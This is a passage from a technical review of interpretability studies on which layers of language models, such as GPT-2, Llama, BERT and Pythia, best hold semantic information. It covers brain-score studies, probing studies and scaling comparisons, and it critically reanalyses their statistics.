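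Kauf and colleagues attribute the similarity between models and the brain mainly to the meanings of words rather than to syntax. This supports a semantic interpretation of brain scores, but it doesn't imply that the middle layers compute the relevant information, because a word's general meaning is already partly available in the vector GPT-2 starts with.

### Almost no differences in GPT-2 small

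Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested directly whether layers differ in how well they predict brain activity. They used fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language, and divided the brain into 416 regions. Their main model was a multilingual version of BERT. For English, they also tested GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

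The researchers computed each listener's difference in brain score between every pair of layers in every region, then averaged these differences across listeners. To test whether an average could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the listeners' differences many times and counted how often the new average was at least as large as the original. They then corrected for having tested 416 regions, separately for each pair of layers.

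| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 |
| Pairs of layers | 66 | 496 |
| Pairs with no significant difference in any region | 92.4% | 75.4% |
| Pairs with at least one significant region | 5 | 122 (24.6%) |
| Most regions that differed for any one pair | 1 of 416 | 58 of 416 |

The five GPT-2 pairs could easily be false positives. Even if no layers differed, up to about 5% of pairs, or roughly three of the 66, could still show a significant region after this kind of correction. The same calculation gives about 25 pairs for Mistral, but Yang and colleagues found 122, so Mistral's layers do seem to differ, most of all layers 1 and 14.

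This makes it hard to defend claims about a single best layer in GPT-2 small. To establish that layer 8 is best, for example, a study has to show that layer 8 reliably predicts brain activity better than the other layers in new listeners, and preferably on new text.

But the result doesn't show that GPT-2's layers predict the brain equally well, because the test may miss fairly large differences. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, the average score across English listeners and regions was only 0.014, or 0.02% of the variance in the signal. Changing how the model represented the delay in blood flow nearly doubled the average, from 0.0076 to 0.0141, but the increase was significant in only 46 of the 416 regions. If GPT-2's scores are similarly low, the test would probably miss a 20% difference between layers.

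The set-up may also have reduced the differences between layers. Yang and colleagues gave the models only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while Hong and colleagues used the longest context each model accepts. With less context, later layers have less to add to a word's initial vector. Averaging the signal over whole regions could also hide differences between smaller areas.

Yang and colleagues suggest that brain scores depend heavily on information that the model preserves across layers. This would explain why scores barely change from layer to layer even though the vectors do. It also fits their finding that FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, scored higher than either the input or the last layer of multilingual BERT. But in 46 regions, the last layer explained some variance that the input vectors did not, so context still contributed something.

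The best layers of multilingual BERT also differed between languages. Early layers did best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and at the back of the brain for French. If a region's best layer reflected its role in understanding language, one would expect more agreement between people who heard the same story.

### Larger models peak closer to the input

Hong and colleagues compared models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2 families. They used the same podcast as Goldstein and colleagues and apparently many of the same electrodes, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. For each of 160 electrodes, they found the relative depth of the layer that best predicted its activity.

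In all four families, the best relative depth fell as the models grew, though at different rates. Hong and colleagues studied the GPT-Neo family in most detail:

| Model | Layers | Best relative depth | Approximate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 12 | About 0.75 | 9 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 44 | Below 0.25 for most electrodes | 11 or lower |

In larger models, the relative depth of the layer that best predicts brain activity is lower by 0.5 or more, but its layer number changes little. For example, layer 9 is at a relative depth of 0.75 in a 12-layer model and 0.20 in a 44-layer model. Hong and colleagues infer that larger models build the representations that matter for predicting brain activity in the same number of layers as smaller ones.

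GPT-2 XL fits less well with the idea that the best layer has the same number in every model, since it best predicts activity in the inferior frontal gyrus at layer 22. In GPT-NeoX, the best layers for the two parts of this region are on average 0.30 and 0.37 of the way through the model, or about layers 13 and 16. These averages include only electrodes that peaked in the first half of the model, so they are biased towards early layers. The GPT-2 XL figure also comes from a different analysis, which used only words the model predicted correctly. Comparing the GPT-2 sizes on the same words and electrodes would be more informative.

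The choice of electrodes may also favour early layers. Both teams kept only electrodes whose signal they could predict from GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors. In the published reviews of *Scale matters* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Hong and colleagues, a reviewer asked whether the results just show how closely larger models track GloVe. If these electrodes respond mostly to individual words, layers that keep word-level information will predict their signals well. The analysis could also miss electrodes that respond only to the combined meaning of several words.

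Larger models also predict brain activity better overall. In fMRI data from three people, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023, *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*) found that prediction scores rose with the logarithm of model size, by about 15% from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues found a similar rise that levelled off at around 7 billion parameters.

Some of this gain may come from longer vectors, which give the regression more predictors. Larger models still did better when Hong and colleagues reduced all vectors to 50 dimensions, although scores were lower overall. But Lin and colleagues, whose study is in the 2025 review, found that the advantage of size shrank or reversed when they compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions.

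It is less clear that size itself changes which layer best predicts brain activity. Hong and colleagues say they replicated Antonello and colleagues' finding that small models peak about three quarters of the way through and larger ones peak earlier. López-Cardona and colleagues describe that finding as a difference between model families. In their account, OPT models peak at about three quarters of their depth, while LLaMA models peak relatively early, which Antonello and colleagues attribute to LLaMA's larger training set.

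The GPT-Neo comparison avoids part of this problem because all four models were trained on the same text. But the largest, GPT-NeoX 20B, differs from the other three in how it splits words into tokens as well as in size.

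## Does the pattern depend on architecture and training?

GPT-2 uses the last layer's vector at "bank" to predict the word that follows. BERT uses it to work out which word belongs at that position. A common explanation for the strength of the middle layers starts from this difference. Next-token training turns a decoder's last layers towards the output, so information about the current word and the text in general is easiest to read before them. This leads to four predictions:

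- In encoders, information about a word should stay readable closer to the output.
- State-space models such as Mamba lack attention but still predict the next token, so their last layers should decline too.
- Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, should leave the peak roughly where it was, because the model still predicts the next token.
- Within one decoder, information about a word should become easier to read in late layers at the position before the word, where the model predicts it.

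### Word properties in ten models

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared five encoders with five decoders on 58 properties of English words, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict each property from the layer's vector for the word. Of the 58 properties, 27 measure how common or familiar a word is, when people learn it, or how quickly and accurately they process it, rather than its meaning.

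The vectors came from the word alone, from the template "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", or from an average over 50 web sentences containing the word. Adding context raised the median score by about 0.11 and improved the score for every property. Words alone gave later and more variable peaks, while words in context gave flatter profiles that stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through much of the network.

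It is odd that the template helps decoders, since the words before the blank are always the same and the question mark after it can't affect how a decoder represents the word. One possible reason is that a word on its own may occupy the first position, where many decoders produce extremely long vectors that could hide the differences between words. If so, these vectors cause some of the late peaks for isolated words.

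The researchers scored each layer in two ways. Raw fit, $R^2_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of the variation in a property that the regression explains for words it was not trained on. For selectivity, they shuffled the property's values among the words, fitted the regression again and subtracted the new score:

$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

This differs from Hewitt and Liang's control task, where a probe could memorise a word's random tag and use it again at test time. Here the test words are new, so what the regression learns from shuffled values cannot help it. Its score falls to between −0.01 and −0.58, so it predicts worse than the average value would. If one layer has a raw fit of 0.50 and a shuffled fit of −0.05, and another has 0.47 and −0.15, the second has the higher selectivity (0.62 against 0.55) only because its regression overfits more.

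The choice of score matters much more for encoders than for decoders:

| Last 20% of the layers | Decoders | Encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of best layers, by selectivity | 0.86% | 7.41% |
| Share of best layers, by raw fit | 0.52% | 29.66% |
| Average drop from the best layer, selectivity | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| Average drop from the best layer, raw fit | 0.051 | 0.027 |

If the best layers were spread evenly, 20% of them would be in the last fifth. The share for decoders is far below this on both scores. The share for encoders is below 20% by selectivity but above it by raw fit. The two scores differ only by the shuffled fit, so the lower figure for encoders must come from differences between layers in how strongly the regression overfits. Raw fit seems the better measure here, and it supports the prediction for encoders.

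The drops are modest even in decoders. A typical late layer loses about half as much raw fit as a word gains from having context.

The comparison doesn't isolate architecture, because the smallest decoder, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the largest encoder, and two of the encoders are embedding models. Models also vary a lot within each class. Qwen3-32B, a decoder, has a sharp peak in the middle, while RoBERTa-Large, an encoder, has a broad profile. But some decoders have profiles as broad as those of the encoders, and some encoders are concentrated around the middle. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that how widely the information is spread depends more on the individual model than on its class.

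The order of the properties is more consistent. Word frequency tends to have an earlier centre of mass than concreteness or pleasantness. With averaged contexts, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings is above 0.30, and exceeds 0.70 for some pairs within a class. This calculation subtracts the lowest layer's score from all the others, which makes the centre of mass less dependent on a high baseline. The subtraction would raise the value for the invented profile in the first section from 0.57 to 0.64.

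### Word senses in Llama 2 and BERT

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, used the Word-in-Context task to find where a model represents a word's sense. Without training a probe, they measured the cosine similarity between a word's vectors in two sentences and answered "same sense" if it exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold for each layer on separate examples.

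A decoder is at a disadvantage in this task because in "the bank of the river", "river" comes after "bank", so the vector at "bank" can't reflect which sense is meant. The researchers therefore also gave Llama 2 each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy, where "bank" follows the "river" in the first copy. In a third version, they asked what the word in the sentence "means in one word:" and took the vector at the final colon.

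| Model | Where they read the vector | Best layer | Approximate relative depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Word in the original sentence | 12 | 0.41 | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 | Word in the second copy | 7 | 0.25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 2 | Colon at the end of the question | 20 | 0.66 | 69.2% |
| BERT-large | Word in the original sentence | 22 | 0.92 | 71.0% |

Word-sense information is easiest to read in the first third of Llama 2 or just above it, and near the top of BERT. Llama 2 has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and BERT-large has 24. These results use vectors standardised to correct for the tendency of all vectors in a layer to point in similar directions. Without this correction, the best layers in the first two rows are 6 and 8.

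Repeating the sentence gave Llama 2 access to the words that follow, which improved its accuracy but didn't move its peak closer to BERT's. This makes the training task a more likely cause of Llama 2's early peak than the missing context, although Llama 2 is also much larger than BERT and had different training data.

Liu and colleagues also tested the fourth prediction by reading the vector one position before the repeated word. Accuracy there rose with depth, while accuracy at the word itself rose in the lower layers and then fell. This is the strongest evidence for the next-token explanation, because both results come from the same model and text, so neither model size nor training data can account for the difference.

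*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. The paper measures the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two sentences that use the word in different senses. In GPT-2 small, the average distance was 0.069 in layers 0 to 3, 0.215 in layers 4 to 8 and 0.167 in layers 9 to 11. The next-token predictions, read with the logit lens, kept diverging until the last layers.

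This fits the explanation, but some of the sentences can't test it. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In both, the words that show which sense is meant come after "bank", so the distance at "bank" reflects other differences between the sentences. In a control with Llama, reordering the same words had a much smaller effect. But the study has no control that uses a word in the same sense in two unrelated sentences, so one can't tell how much of the distance comes from the difference in sense.

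Their patching experiment has a similar problem. Its example pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", but in a decoder "bank" has exactly the same vector in both sentences, so swapping the vectors can't change anything. For other pairs, patching the word's whole vector in the late layers of GPT-2 small reproduced about 97% of the other sentence's top ten predictions. As with Hatua's late patches, this result is almost unavoidable if the model makes these predictions at the patched position.

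### Word form and meaning in models of equal size

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compares encoders and decoders more fairly. GPT-2 small, BERT-base and ELECTRA-base all have 12 layers, 3,072 MLP neurons per layer and 110 to 124 million parameters. ELECTRA is an encoder like BERT, but it learns to detect replaced tokens instead of filling in masked ones.

The researchers measured how similar the MLP neuron activations are for two words in context. The pairs could share a word, a sense, both or neither. If $O$ is the average similarity for each kind of pair, their ratio compares the effect of word form with that of meaning:

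$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{O_{\text{same word, different sense}} - O_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{O_{\text{same word, same sense}} - O_{\text{different word, different sense}}}$$

A positive ratio means that two uses of "bank" with different senses activate more similar neurons than two synonyms do. The ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers of GPT-2 small and more steeply in the two encoders, but it stayed above zero at every layer of every model tested. So even in the middle layers, the neurons reflect the word itself more than its meaning.

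The models are about the same size, so size can't explain the steeper fall. But the encoders also see the words on both sides, which helps them separate the senses, so this result doesn't show that the training task is responsible. The ratio also keeps falling towards GPT-2's output, so word form loses influence relative to meaning in the layers where other measures of meaning decline.

### Whole programs

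A code model can represent both what a whole program does and what its individual tokens mean. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) collected 7,735 solutions to programming-competition problems in 11 languages. They averaged each program's token vectors and trained linear probes on the averages to predict tags that describe the problem.

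In two decoders, CodeLlama 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, accuracy peaked at 0.5 to 0.6 of the depth and then gradually declined. In StarEncoder, an encoder with 145 million parameters, accuracy was lower, varied less across layers and peaked later. As in the comparisons of word properties and word senses, information stays readable closer to the output in the encoder, though StarEncoder is also by far the smallest of the three models.

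Diera and colleagues' probe identified the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer, so a high score at middle depth doesn't by itself show a semantic stage. They also compared the similarity of solutions to the same problem in different languages with that of solutions to unrelated problems. The gap was largest at intermediate to late depth.

These peaks and the results for Llama 2 suggest that word meaning and whole-text meaning are easiest to read at different depths. CodeLlama 7B is a 32-layer Llama 2 model trained further on code, so the two models have the same basic design. Llama 2 best distinguishes a word's senses at about 0.2 to 0.4 of its depth, while the type of problem is easiest to read from CodeLlama at 0.5 to 0.6. This may be because the type of problem depends on many parts of a program, which take more layers to combine.

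The studies also use different kinds of text, pooling and methods for reading a layer, any of which could shift a peak. A better test would probe CodeLlama for both the role of a single variable and the purpose of the whole program, using the same solutions and the same kind of probe.

### State-space and instruction-tuned models

The prediction holds weakly for state-space models. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports that the best intermediate layer of Mamba 130M gives better text embeddings than its last layer, though the gain may be as small as 2%. Entropy changes little with depth in Mamba, so sharp changes in entropy seem to depend on attention. The weaker last layer could instead come from next-token training.

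Training a model to predict what comes next may have similar effects outside language. Skean and colleagues found that vision transformers trained to predict the next part of an image also compress information in their middle layers. But in language decoders, much of this compression comes from one vector with a very large magnitude, so the similarity doesn't show that vision models also have a semantic stage.

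There is less evidence on instruction tuning. When Diera and colleagues repeated a search task with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder, it matched solutions across languages 12.9% better than the original and matched English descriptions to code 24.7% better. They tested both models only at middle depth, so the result shows that this layer became more useful but not whether the peak moved. In the earlier tests by Rizwan and colleagues, the original and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma all tended to give their best embeddings near the top layer. This suggests that tuning doesn't move the peak far, as the explanation predicts. However, a peak near the top is surprising if next-token training weakens the last layers.

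### Moving the MLPs to the middle

Probes can't show whether a model needs its middle layers more than the others, but training a model from scratch with more capacity in the middle layers can test this. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) did so in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*. They removed the MLPs from some layers and enlarged those in the rest, keeping the total number of parameters the same. All layers kept their attention.

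The enlarged MLPs occupied 10% to 90% of the layers, at the start, in the middle or at the end of the model. The researchers trained each version on educational web text and computed its relative improvement over a normal model, averaged over several benchmarks:

| Parameters | Layers | MLPs in the middle 70% | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285M | 12 | +3.78% | +4.72% (last 90%) |
| 570M | 24 | +1.81% | +1.34% (last 90%) |
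| 570M | 40 | +3.36% | +3.41% (first 90%) |
| 1.2B | 40 | +1.29% | +0.69% (first 70%) |

At 1.2 billion parameters, the researchers tested only the three versions with MLPs in 70% of the layers. Placing MLPs in the middle 70% is the most consistent choice across the four models, but it comes first in only two. In the 12-layer model, this version has MLPs in layers 3 to 10, so it doesn't test the middle third alone. When the researchers concentrated the MLPs in 10% or 30% of the layers, performance fell on most benchmarks, wherever those layers were. The results therefore suggest that the first and last few MLPs are dispensable, but not that a small group of middle layers accounts for most of the model's performance.

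The middle version's advantage in the largest model depends on one of the eight results in the average, a 6.47% improvement in perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. If the average weights all eight equally, leaving out this result reduces the middle version's gain to about 0.6% and raises that of the version with early MLPs to about 0.8%.

Ikeda and colleagues also calculated an importance score for each layer by dividing the loss of each altered model equally among the layers without MLPs. Scores were above average in layers 3 to 10 of 12, 7 to 18 of 24 and 5 to 28 of 40. But the method is biased towards the central layers, because they lose their MLPs only in models where at least half of the layers do, and these models tend to perform badly. The outer layers also lose theirs in models where fewer layers are altered. Removing equally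 large blocks from every part of the model would give a fairer ranking.

Even so, the experiment tests whether extra capacity in the middle layers is useful more directly than a probe does. If the middle layers only carried information that earlier layers had computed, a probe could still score highly there, but larger MLPs would be unlikely to improve the model. However, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the extra capacity for meaning. The middle version of the largest model improved by 3.06% on questions about facts, which fits the evidence that MLPs help to retrieve them, but it got 1.83% worse on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. During training, a model can also move a function to whichever layers have MLPs, so the best place for extra capacity may not be where an ordinary model performs that function.

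### Where the model normalises its vectors

Encoders and decoders often differ in normalisation too. GPT-2 normalises only the input of each part of a layer, while BERT normalises the sum after each addition. Writing $u_\ell$ for what one part adds, and treating each layer as a single part for simplicity, the two designs are

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1})\big) \quad\text{and}\quad h_\ell = \mathrm{LN}\big(h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

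In GPT-2's design, the stream can grow with depth, so an addition of the same length changes its direction less in later layers. If the starting vector and every addition have length 1, and each addition is at right angles to the stream, the stream has length $\sqrt{\ell}$ before layer $\ell$. Layer 4 then turns it by 27 degrees, and layer 48 by 8. In BERT's design, normalisation resets the length after each addition, so a late layer can turn the vector as far as an early one.

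Growth of this kind could make a decoder's later layers look redundant whatever the decoder is trained to predict. Real models can compensate by writing longer vectors, and Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs grow in the last layers. All the models that Ikeda and colleagues trained use GPT-2's placement of normalisation, so the benefit of moving MLPs away from the ends may be specific to that placement. Training the same decoder on the same data with each placement would separate the effect of normalisation from that of next-token prediction.

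## Do the layers that hold semantic information move as models grow?

GPT-2 XL has four times as many layers as GPT-2 small, so a finding about layer 8 of one model doesn't show where to look in the other. Most comparisons between sizes suggest that the peak in semantic information moves to a different layer number as models grow. It is less clear whether the peak stays at the same relative depth, because many peaks are broad and few studies cover more than two or three sizes of one family. The peak's position can also differ more between models of equal depth from different families than between a small and a large model from the same family.

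### Fixed steps or stretched stages

Suppose a semantic property is easiest to read at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, counting from 1. Under the fixed-step hypothesis, computing the property takes a fixed number of steps, such as moving information about "not" to "good" and then combining the two, so a deeper model can also finish in its first eight layers. Under the proportional hypothesis, training spreads the work over all the layers, so each layer does less and the property is easiest to read at a later layer in a deeper model.

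| Model | Layers | Peak if the number of steps is fixed | Peak if the stages stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | Layer 8 (0.67) | Layer 8 (0.67) |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | Layer 8 (0.33) | Layer 16 (0.67) |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | Layer 8 (0.22) | Layer 24 (0.67) |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Layer 8 (0.17) | Layer 32 (0.67) |

If the number of steps were fixed, the peak in GPT-2 XL would be in the first sixth of the model, and the claim that middle layers process meaning could hold only for small models. Hong and colleagues favour something like this hypothesis for the layers that best predict brain activity. Lad and colleagues' suggestion that each layer of GPT-2 XL makes a smaller change fits the proportional hypothesis. Deep models can also lose more of their layers without much harm, which is compatible with both hypotheses because the extra layers could either divide the processing between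 them or contribute little.

A peak could also move partway between the two predictions. If the best layer $\ell^*$ grows as a power of the number of layers $L$, two models from the same family are enough to estimate the exponent:

$$\ell^* \propto L^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln(\ell^*_2/\ell^*_1)}{\ln(L_2/L_1)}$$

The fixed-step hypothesis implies $\alpha = 0$ and the proportional one $\alpha = 1$. A value above 1 means the peak gets closer to the output as the model gets deeper. This could happen if preparing the next token takes about the same number of layers in every model, so that information about the text stays readable until a few layers before the end.

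Comparing GPT-2 models can't separate the effects of depth and width, because each larger version has both more layers and longer vectors. The Pythia family includes models that differ in only one of the two. Its 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, but their vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. Neither hypothesis predicts a shift between these two models, so a shift would show that width or total size matters separately from depth. Comparing the 1.4B model with the 1B model, which has the same width but only 16 layers, tests the effect of depth. If the peak were at layer 8 of the 1B model, the fixed-step hypothesis would predict a peak at layer 8 of the 1.4B model, and the proportional hypothesis would predict one at layer 12.

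### Semantic roles in GPT-2 and Pythia

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) compared model sizes within both families, though only up to Pythia 410M. The task is to identify who did what to whom. The model reads a question and then a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and "The dog took a long walk in the park". A linear probe on one layer's vectors then has to pick the first and last tokens of the answer, "The dog".

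The F1 score measures the probe's success by combining the share of its chosen tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that it chose. If the answer is "a long walk" and the probe picks "long walk", its F1 score is 80%.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 1 | 17% |
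| Pythia 160M | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 10 | 42% |

The Pythia layer numbers are calculated from the percentages. As the models grow, the best relative depth falls in GPT-2 and rises in Pythia. The best layer's number rises in both families, which is evidence against a fixed number of steps, but the exponent varies widely, from 0.63 for GPT-2 to 1.3 between the two largest Pythia models and 2.0 between the two smallest.

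Some of this disagreement may come from how the paper numbers the layers. Griffiths and Musolesi call the last layer of one of their own eight-layer models "block 7", which suggests that they count from 0. If they also counted from 0 in GPT-2 and Pythia, renumbering from 1 makes the best layers 12 and 18 in GPT-2, and 2, 5 and 11 in Pythia. The exponent between the two largest Pythia models then falls to 1.1, which is close to proportional growth, and GPT-2's exponent barely changes.

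The trend in Pythia also depends heavily on its smallest model. Pythia 70M has six layers, so each layer is 17 percentage points of depth. If its best layer were one layer higher, it would be at the same relative depth as the best layer of Pythia 160M. For GPT-2 there are only two sizes, which are too few to establish a trend.

The difference between the families is much clearer than the effect of size. GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M both have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, but their best layers are seven layers apart. The gap is the same for GPT-2 medium and Pythia 410M, which also match in depth and width. The families differ in their training text, in how they split words into tokens, and in whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel. Any of these differences could be responsible. Griffiths and Musolesi describe both families as confirming a gradient with depth, but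 that is hard to reconcile with Pythia 70M, whose best layer is near the input.

They also trained four small models, with two, four, six and eight layers, on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. In all four, the probe did best at the last layer, a relative depth of 1.0. This fits the proportional hypothesis, but the result would be the same if the task took more steps than the models have layers, because the last layer would then always be the furthest along in the task.

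The GPT-2 results could have the same explanation. If the task takes about 17 layers in GPT-2's design, GPT-2 medium should peak near layer 17 and GPT-2 small at or near its last layer, and both do. Only the Pythia results, which peak well below the top layer, contradict a fixed number of steps. Testing GPT-2 large would help distinguish the fixed-step hypothesis, which predicts a peak near layer 17, from the proportional one, which predicts a peak near layer 26.

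Even the best layers have low F1 scores, 31.2% in GPT-2 small and 35.1% in GPT-2 medium. One reason may be that a decoder can't look ahead. When the model reads "The" at the start of the sentence, it hasn't yet read "dog" or "took", so the probe has to find the start of the answer from the question and the word's position. If some layers preserve information about position more clearly than others, they could score better without containing more information about roles.

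### Neurons for agents and times

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for MLP neurons that respond to particular roles. They found the main directions in which activations vary, kept those that separate the roles, and chose the neurons that contribute most to them, up to 20 per layer. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they trained the probe, set the chosen neurons to zero, and tested the probe again without retraining it. The table shows the change in F1 score, in percentage points, on questions about the same role. The ± values are standard deviations over five runs.

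| Model | Agent neurons removed | Time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −9.4 ± 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.8 ± 0.7 | −3.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia 70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | |
| Pythia 160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | |
| Pythia 410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | −1.2 ± 0.9 |

Removing randomly chosen neurons changed the average score by at most 0.4 points. In both families, the neurons for agents (whoever performs the action) mattered much less in the larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi infer that larger models spread information about roles over more neurons.

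The time neurons in GPT-2 show the opposite pattern, with a larger effect in the medium model. The loss of specialised neurons may be specific to agents, or the method may miss the relevant neurons in some models. The method also picks at most 20 neurons per layer, regardless of the layer's width, so it removes a smaller share of the layer's neurons in a wider model.

They make the stronger claim that, in their own models, agent neurons start to interfere with the task as size increases. In the largest model, which has 57 million parameters excluding its token and position vectors, removing these neurons before fine-tuning raised the score on agent questions by 14.4 points. But this is weak evidence of interference, because it comes from a single training run in which the intact model scored only 5.4% overall, compared with 65.8% in the main fine-tuning experiment. In Pythia 410M, the increase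 was 0.5 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

These ablations test how many neurons matter, but not which layers those neurons are in. In the four-layer model, the neurons most selective for agents, locations and manner were mostly in the first two layers, although the probe performed best on the last layer. The model may therefore start to separate roles well before the layer where the probe can best identify them.

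Another of their experiments bears more directly on the number of steps. They set each attention part and each MLP to zero in turn, measured the effect on agent questions, and counted how many parts account for 80% of the total effect. Averaged over three runs, the count is 11.3 of 24 parts in GPT-2 small and 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 medium. If both models did the task in the same number of steps, we would expect similar counts. Instead, the count nearly doubles, and the share of important parts stays almost the same. However, zeroing a part can also damage processing unrelated to roles, which would make the effects look more evenly spread than the relevant computation is.

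### Relations between words

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of word meanings, added 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into short sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They then trained a probe to predict which of the five classes a pair belonged to from the average of each sentence's token vectors. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. No word occurred in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe could not succeed just by memorising words.

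The table gives the average accuracy over all layers, followed by the accuracy at the best layer:

| Relation | Example | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | happy, joyful | .46, .49 | .50, .54 | .72, .74 |
| Opposite meaning | happy, sad | .65, .68 | .68, .73 | .91, .98 |
| More general | dog, animal | .50, .54 | .52, .56 | .66, .75 |
| More specific | dog, beagle | .55, .58 | .59, .64 | .80, .84 |

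Accuracy depends much more on the model than on the layer. In GPT-2 small, the best layer's accuracy is only .04 or .05 above the average layer's, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about .03 in each direction. The intervals for the location of the peak are also broad, and the order in which the relations peak changes from model to model. Diera and Scherp conclude that no layer is specifically responsible for these relations, and their data support this conclusion well.

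They also say that most of the signal is in the middle layers, because the centre of mass is near 0.5 for every relation in every model. Their version numbers the layers from 0 and divides by the highest layer number:

$$C_0 = \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} w_k\,\frac{k}{L-1}, \qquad w_k = \frac{A_k}{A_0 + A_1 + \dots + A_{L-1}}$$

Here $A_k$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $k$. If the accuracy is the same at every layer, each weight $w_k$ is $1/L$ and $C_0$ is exactly 0.5, whatever the number of layers. A centre near 0.5 is therefore consistent with depth making no difference to accuracy.

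Even a clear trend in accuracy across layers would hardly move the centre of mass. For opposites in GPT-2 small, the average accuracy is .68 and the highest is .73. These figures would fit a straight-line rise from .63 at the first layer to .73 at the last. Accuracy would then peak at the last layer, but the centre of mass would be 0.51. Subtracting the lowest layer's accuracy from all the others, as Tikhomirova and Wulff did for word properties, would raise the centre to 0.70. The reported centres therefore can't show that the information is concentrated in the middle, or that its location stays the same as models grow.

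The best layer also often changed when Diera and Scherp reversed the words in the general and specific pairs and swapped the correct labels accordingly. Accuracy for the "more specific" pairs fell by .24 in Pythia, .29 in GPT-2 and .24 in Llama, so the much larger Llama was no more robust to the reversal than Pythia. For the "more general" pairs, it fell by only .07 to .09. The probe may rely partly on which words tend to occur in which position, rather than on the direction of the relation.

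The effect of size is clearer in the paper's feature-editing experiment. It used sparse autoencoders to select about 1% of the features at each layer, the ones with the most weight in a probe, and inserted the features for a relation into sentences about unrelated words. In Llama, this increased the share of sentences that the probe assigned to that relation by at least 66 percentage points, compared with at most 9 in GPT-2 small. The experiment measures only the probe's decision, not the model's next word, and the three models need different autoencoders, which may vary in quality. The results suggest that a few features capture these relations better in Llama, but they don't show that the relations move to different layers.

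### Two peaks in Llama 3.3 70B

The models that Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, compared differ much more in depth. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct has 80. Bogdan trained classifiers and regressions on three kinds of short text:

- Single objects, such as "An apple", where the classifier predicts a property such as being edible.
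- Pairs, such as "A church and organ", where it predicts whether the two are related.
- Analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", where it has to detect swapped words.

In the smaller model, properties of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two items in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. This order makes sense because an analogy is a relation between two relations. The layers for single objects are in the first quarter of the model and those for analogies end by about the midpoint, so only the last part of the sequence reaches the middle third.

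In the larger model, relations and analogies have two peaks each, one in layers 12 to 16 and another in layers 25 to 33, with a dip between them. The smaller model's ranges show what each hypothesis predicts:

| Information | Llama 3.2 3B | 70B if steps are fixed | 70B if stages stretch | 70B as observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between two items | 8–12 | 8–12 | 23–34 | 12–16 and 25–33 |
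| Analogies of four items | 10–15 | 10–15 | 29–43 | 12–16 and 25–33 |

Both peaks are in the first half of the model, at relative depths of about 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.31 to 0.41. The later peak for relations is almost exactly where the proportional hypothesis predicts. The earlier peak is closer to the fixed-step prediction, especially for analogies. A study that reported only the highest-scoring layer could therefore support either hypothesis, depending on which peak was slightly higher.

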